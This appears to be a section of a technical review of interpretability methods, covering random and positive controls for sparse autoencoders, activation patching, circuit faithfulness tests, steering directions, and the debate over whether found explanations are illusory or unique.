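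This experiment changed the amount of data but not the seed, so the matches may partly come from a shared starting point. Ghosh and colleagues print three examples of matched latents, and in two of them the latent has the same number in both SAEs (2782 and 1507). With at least 16,384 latents in each SAE, this would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights. In one of these pairs, the two directions had a similarity below 0.2 and quite different descriptions, one about the word "average" and the other about mathematical formatting. A second reference SAE, trained on all 500 million tokens from a different seed, would show how much agreement to expect when data is plentiful. If that agreement were near the 30 to 42% that Paulo and Belrose found for other models, the 29% at 50 million tokens would already be close to the expected maximum.

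High overlap between seeds would not show that the language model had learned the shared latents. Two SAEs trained on the same random network could also share a latent for "Tuesday", because the word is equally easy for both to find. A researcher can check for this by running the seed comparison on a random network as well and seeing how much overlap remains.

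## Random controls for interventions and circuits

Probes and SAEs don't show whether a model uses what they find, so researchers test this with interventions. Interventions also need controls, partly because almost any deletion can do some damage and a flexible search can find an effective change in a place the model doesn't normally use.

### Deletion and patching

To test a component by deletion, a researcher:

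1. runs the model on a prompt and records the output,
2. runs it again but sets the component's activation to a constant, such as zero or its average,
3. compares the two outputs.

Patching copies an activation from a model's run on one prompt into its run on another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The researcher saves a component's activation on that prompt and copies it into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably helps it recall where landmarks are.

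Evidence from an intervention seems stronger than a correlation because it rules out a common alternative explanation. Suppose the activations at one layer predict whether a model will refuse a request. Joshi and colleagues point out that an earlier layer might represent some other concept that influences both these activations and the refusal. The activations would then predict refusal without contributing to it. When a researcher sets the activations directly, the earlier layer no longer determines them, so a change in the refusal rate must come from the activations.

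As with the heads in the IOI circuit, the experiment supports a claim only about the conditions tested, not about others such as new kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

The result also depends on the replacement value. A component may never produce zero in normal use, so setting it to zero can disrupt later layers in ways unrelated to the task. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) describes an alternative that takes the replacement from a slightly altered prompt. For "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", the model should continue with a number above 73. Changing 1973 to 1901 keeps the sentence's meaning but removes that constraint, so using activations from the altered prompt removes little besides the information under study.

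### Testing six published circuits

Shi and colleagues used both kinds of replacement to test six circuits from earlier papers. They treated a circuit as a set of connections between attention heads and MLP layers, and tested three properties that an ideal circuit should have:

- *Equivalence.* The circuit alone should perform as well as the full model. On a random input, each should have a roughly equal chance of scoring higher than the other (between 40% and 60%).
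- *Independence.* Without the circuit, the rest of the model should have no information about the task, so its scores should be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores.
- *Minimality.* Every connection should matter. To estimate the effect of an unnecessary connection, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and deleted a connection from each. They then checked whether deleting any of the circuit's own connections had a similarly small effect.

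Two of the circuits came from transformers compiled with Tracr, and the others came from trained models.

| Circuit | Task | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, reversal | Reverse a sequence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Tracr, proportion | Calculate what share of the tokens are "x" | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Complete a repeated phrase | Fail | Pass | Pass |
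| Docstring | Name the next variable in a program's documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Greater-than | Complete a date range with a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| IOI | Complete a sentence with the right name | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The induction and docstring circuits are small and come from toy transformers, while the two that failed every test come from GPT-2 small. A circuit that fails these tests may still have value. If it is consistently a little worse than the model, it will fail the equivalence test even if it reproduces most of the model's performance, as the IOI circuit does.

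Passing can also be weak evidence that a circuit is good. A circuit passes each of the three tests unless the data show a violation, so a test with too few examples would let bad circuits through. Shi and colleagues say they did not measure how often bad circuits pass the equivalence and independence tests.

The minimality failures were large. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's connections, and about a fifth of the IOI circuit's, without making either circuit much less faithful to the model. Even the docstring circuit, which passed, contained a few connections they could remove with no effect. It passed because the randomly added connections had almost no effect, so nearly any connection looked important by comparison.

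### Comparison with random circuits

Shi and colleagues also set an easier test of whether a published circuit matches the model's behaviour better than a random one. They built each random circuit by adding random paths from the input to the output until it reached a chosen size, and drew 100 of them for each comparison. To pass, a published circuit had to beat at least 96 of the 100, which is enough to conclude, at the 5% significance level, that it is better than at least 90% of all such random circuits.

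Of the four circuits from trained models, the IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the full model's connections, and the induction and docstring circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30%.

A random circuit that contains most of the model is easier to beat than it sounds, because it will probably omit a connection the task needs. If a task needs 20 particular connections, and a random circuit includes each independently with probability 0.9, it will include all 20 with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If the task needs 100 connections, the probability is about 1 in 38,000. The comparison therefore shows that the published connections are not an arbitrary selection, though another carefully chosen circuit might do equally well.

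Deletion gave less consistent results. Deleting any of the four circuits did more damage than deleting a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model, including the published circuit, deleting the docstring circuit no longer did significantly more damage.

For greater-than and IOI, replacing the whole model's activations with those from an altered prompt did less damage than replacing only the circuit's. This did not happen when Shi and colleagues replaced activations with zeros. A likely reason is that replacing everything gives the model's normal output on the altered prompt, while replacing only the circuit's mixes activations from two prompts in a way that never occurs when the model runs normally. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from deleting a circuit is not enough to judge it by, particularly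 when the replacement activations come from an altered prompt.

### Random directions of the same length

Researchers who intervene on directions instead of components need a similar control. Steering, for example, adds a multiple of a direction v to a model's activations h:

h → h + αv

If adding a multiple of a vector v to a model's activations changes the output, the cause may be v's particular direction or just the size of the addition. To tell which, a researcher can draw random vectors, scale them to the same length as v, add the same multiple of each, and compare the outputs.

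The lengths have to match because most transformers rescale their activations to a standard length before each layer processes them. Suppose the added vector is m times as long as h. In a space with many dimensions, the two are usually nearly at right angles, so by Pythagoras their sum is √(1 + m²) times as long as h. After rescaling, the original activations keep only

1/√(1 + m²)

of their strength. This is 98% for m = 0.2, 71% for m = 1 and 32% for m = 3. A strong push in any direction therefore weakens everything else that the activations represent. A model might stop refusing requests for that reason alone, and a comparison with shorter random vectors would make the chosen direction look responsible.

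A random direction can be too easy to beat as a control when the push is small. A small push of size α along a direction v of length 1 changes an output score by approximately α(g · v), where g is the gradient of the score with respect to the activations. If v is random, the typical size of g · v is 1/√d of its maximum in d dimensions, or 1/48 in a layer with 2,304 dimensions. Almost any direction along which the model's activations normally vary may have a larger effect, whether or not it represents the concept the researcher has in mind.

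A stricter control uses directions computed from the same activations as v. If v is the difference between the average activations on two sets of texts, the researcher can shuffle the labels and calculate the difference again. The new vector will usually be much shorter than v because the shuffled sets have similar averages, so the researcher must scale it up to the same length. In *What Would Falsify It?*, this control reproduced most of the effect, a problem that a comparison with purely random directions could easily have missed.

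As with random networks, 19 random directions are enough for a test at the 5% level, provided the researcher chose the real direction without looking at the results.

### A patch that activates a dormant path

Patching along a direction can also mislead when the direction beats every random one. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units:

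h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so Makelov and colleagues call it *dormant*. The third carries the signal.

To patch along a direction v of length 1, a researcher measures how far apart two sets of activations are along v and moves the first set by that amount. If h comes from the current input and h′ from the other input, the result is

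h + ((h′ − h) · v) v

Let the current input be 1 and the other input 5, so h = (1, 0, 1) and h′ = (5, 0, 5). A successful patch should change the output from 1 to 5.

1. Patching the third unit alone gives (1, 0, 5), and the output is 5, as it should be.
2. Patching the first unit alone gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1.
3. Patching the second unit alone changes nothing, because it is 0 for both inputs.
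4. Patching along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, an equal mixture of the first two units, gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The mixture works perfectly, although neither part has any effect alone and the third unit still holds the old value. The patch measures a difference in the first unit and writes half of it to the second, which activates a path the network never uses. A researcher who saw only the output would conclude that the mixture carries the signal.

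Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They used *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which finds directions by gradient descent that change the output in a chosen way when patched. They looked for a direction that represents which of the two names comes first, and patched it between sentences that differ only in name order. Their search included an MLP layer that, according to Wang and colleagues, contributes very little to the task.

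| What they patched | Average reduction in the logit difference | Answers that switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

A reduction of 100% would remove the model's average preference for the right name. Patching the direction in the MLP layer achieves almost half of that, even though patching the whole layer, which includes this direction, slightly helps the model give the right answer. Much of the direction lies in the *nullspace* of the layer's output weights, the set of directions those weights ignore. When Makelov and colleagues removed that part, which has no effect on its own, most of the patch's effect disappeared. The nullspace occupies at least 2,304 of the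 layer's 3,072 dimensions, so the search could use many directions that don't affect the layer's output.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, include several of the people who developed DAS. They object that the test for an illusion also condemns the correct direction in the tiny network, which is the third unit, (0, 0, 1):

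1. The output weights are (0, 2, 1). The part of (0, 0, 1) that they ignore is (0, −0.4, 0.8), which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2).
2. The two sets of activations differ by (4, 0, 4). Along the remaining part, this difference is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8.
3. The patch adds 0.8 × (0, 0.4, 0.2) = (0, 0.32, 0.16) to the activations, so the output rises by 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8.
4. The new output is 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect survives.

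By this calculation, the correct direction is also an illusion. But this result depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length of about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues define patching for vectors of length 1, and Wu and colleagues note that their code does rescale the parts. The reply claims that rescaling makes the problem worse, but in this network it removes the problem. When the remaining vector is scaled to length 1, the patch adds (0, 1.6, 0.8) and the output is 5, so the patch keeps its full effect.

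Rescaling doesn't fix the test, though, because the misleading mixture also gives 5 after the same rescaling. Without rescaling, the mixture gives 2.6, which is better than the correct direction's 1.8. Neither version of the test can identify the misleading direction in the network that Makelov and colleagues designed to illustrate it, so Wu and colleagues are right to distrust the test there.

They also reject the word "illusion". In their view, a network's activations normally vary along directions that later weights ignore, and a patch that exploits this reveals a fact about the network's geometry. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in their tiny network are artificial, because rotating the hidden layer makes the "illusory" direction the one that carries the signal. They argue that this doesn't apply to GPT-2, where such a rotation would have to mix activations from different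 components.

The two sides also disagree about how to measure success. Wu and colleagues regard switching 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, and report that DAS reached about 85% in a study of another model. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argue that circuits often have several components carrying the same signal, so one that accounts for nearly half the preference is important even if it rarely changes the answer by itself.

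The comparison with the whole layer is the best evidence for an illusion in GPT-2 because it doesn't depend on the disputed test. It could still mislead if the layer contained two directions that both carry the signal and normally cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely because their results suggest that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components contains an effective direction. If they are right, finding one is very weak evidence that the model uses the layer for the task.

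### When deletion has no effect

A deletion experiment can also miss a component that matters. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they deleted one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. They also found that late MLP layers tend to reduce the score of the most likely next token. The backup name movers in the IOI circuit compensate in a similar way.

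Suppose component A adds 6 to the score of the right answer, and a later component B adds 5 if A is missing and nothing otherwise. Deleting A lowers the score by only 1, deleting B alone has no effect, and deleting both lowers the score by 6. A researcher who deleted one component at a time would conclude that neither matters much.

McGrath and colleagues saw such backups even in models trained without dropout, so the absence of dropout doesn't rule them out. Dropout might be expected to produce backups because it trains a network to work without some of its units.

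One remedy is to measure A's direct effect by deleting A while holding every later component at its normal value. In the example, this gives the full 6. Another remedy is to delete components together, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the size of the group. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats backups as a case of *overdetermination*, in which any one of several pathways is enough to produce the same behaviour. It distinguishes this from *underspecification*, in which many explanations fit the observations because they contain too little information. Restricting the kinds of explanation allowed helps with underspecification, but researchers need more varied interventions to deal with overdetermination.

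### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Random controls can show that an explanation is better than chance, but several incompatible explanations may all meet that standard. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how common this is in networks small enough that they could list the possible explanations.

They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A program could do this in several ways, for example:

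- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

Both formulas always give the right answer, but their intermediate steps differ. Méloux and colleagues looked for explanations using two strategies.

The first strategy starts by testing every subset of the network's units and connections, which yielded 85 circuits that reproduced XOR perfectly. The next step is to look for ways to read each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, with some of its activations standing for 0 and others for 1. The circuits had an average of about 536 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total.

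The second strategy starts with an algorithm and uses interventions to look for its intermediate steps in the network. Tests of just two candidate algorithms found 159 places where the network's responses perfectly matched those of the algorithm being tested. Both algorithms had matches, so even this causal test did not single out one.

When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two to five units, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one explanation under the first strategy, and fewer than 2% did under the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decrease levelled off after four gates.

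Some of this variety is less troubling than it seems from the totals. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, but a network may contain two copies of it. Many of the 85 circuits probably also overlap, since adding an unimportant unit to a perfect circuit often gives another perfect circuit. But neither point explains how two different algorithms can both pass the same causal test, and Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one.

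The networks are tiny, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may behave differently. They also searched the last few layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 circuits that worked. This suggests that size alone doesn't remove the problem, though the part they searched was only three units wide.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

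Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a more general result about the second strategy. The usual way to test whether a network follows an algorithm, and the basis of DAS, is as follows:

1. Choose an *alignment map*, a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into an equally long list of new coordinates.
2. Assign a separate group of coordinates to each intermediate variable of the algorithm.
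3. Run the network on one input, but replace one group with its values from a second input.
4. Reverse the map and let the network finish.
5. Check whether the output is what the algorithm would give after the same replacement.

The share of correct outputs is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. Researchers have usually allowed only linear maps, which in effect rotate the activations. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They proved that a perfect map then exists between any network and any algorithm that meet five assumptions:

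- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Each layer's activations are different for every input, so no information about the input is lost.
- At every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption explains why the result is possible. If the activations identify the input, an unrestricted map can work like a lookup table. It can identify the inputs the coordinates came from, compute the algorithm's answer, and output activations that make the later layers produce that answer. The map then performs the algorithm, and the network only turns these activations into an output.

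The last assumption excludes random networks, which can't solve the task, so the evidence about them comes from experiments. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million weights on the IOI task. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the person giving something away was the first or second of the two people named. With a flexible non-linear map, accuracy was close to 100% for randomly initialised models of every size, although only the two largest models could do the task even after training.

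Restricting the map to linear functions restored much of the test's value. For the largest model, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only at the end of training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance on the task. In a small network trained to compare pairs of inputs, the intermediate variables were harder to manipulate with linear maps in the third layer than in earlier ones, but this difference disappeared with non-linear maps.

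The restriction to linear maps is justified only to the extent that models represent the relevant variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues lean towards this view but say they can't justify it formally, and they cite evidence that some representations are not linear. A linear map would miss those. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself, so they may be computing part of the answer. The problem closely resembles the debate over how complex a probe should be, and a test on random networks is useful for the same reason.

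A held-out test gives further protection. The near-perfect maps worked on new sentences, but accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues trained on one set of names and tested on another. The maps had evidently learned something about particular names instead of a general rule. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that a researcher could learn it from limited data or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

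### Does an explanation have to be unique?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* responds to these results by changing what researchers should expect from an explanation. It treats an explanation as a *surrogate model*, a simpler model that answers a chosen set of questions about the network. The researcher has to specify three things:

1. which questions the explanation should answer, and how much each one matters,
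2. what form the explanation may take, such as a circuit or a linear probe,
3. how to measure its errors.

For the IOI circuit, the questions might be how deleting each possible set of three heads changes the logit difference. Any circuit with at most 30 heads might count as an explanation, and the error might be the average gap between the circuit's logit difference and the model's. If two circuits have equally small errors, a researcher who only wants to predict the effects of such deletions can use either.

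Méloux and colleagues also consider this pragmatic view and think it helps explain the dispute over patching, since a direction found by DAS can be useful for predicting and controlling a model even if the model doesn't normally use it. Someone who wants to change a model's answers may not care whether the path was dormant, but it matters for explaining why the model gave its original answer.

The pragmatic answer works less well for safety, where researchers often want to know how a model will behave in situations they can't test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself warns that two explanations that agree on every tested intervention may make different predictions about a new one. Choosing between them then requires an experiment for which they predict different results, as it does for two rules that fit the same outputs.

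### Circuits known in advance

When a method fails to find a unique or faithful explanation, the cause can be the method or the network. Positive controls help separate these possibilities because the researcher knows the right answer. Shi and colleagues used the two Tracr transformers, whose circuits passed all three strict tests, as positive controls. Since some circuits can pass these tests, the failures of the IOI and greater-than circuits are more informative.

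But Shi and colleagues gave the tests the correct circuits, so the result shows that the tests accept a correct circuit, not that a search method would find one. To test a search method, a researcher would have to hide the program, run the search, and count the true connections it recovers and the false ones it adds.

Compiled transformers also contain little besides a single program each, whereas GPT-2 small uses the same heads for many tasks. A trained network might fail the independence test because several of its parts carry the same information, even if the published circuit correctly describes one of them. The networks trained to imitate compiled programs in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* are somewhat closer to ordinary ones, but researchers chose their mechanisms too.

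Knowing every weight is not enough to make a network a positive control. Makelov and colleagues chose all the weights of their three-unit network, but researchers still disputed which of its directions are illusory. Méloux and colleagues could inspect every unit of their XOR networks and still found thousands of explanations for them. A compiled program gives researchers an intended explanation to compare with, but others might also fit the compiled network. A fair test of a method on such a network would therefore count these alternatives as well as check whether the method recovers the intended program.
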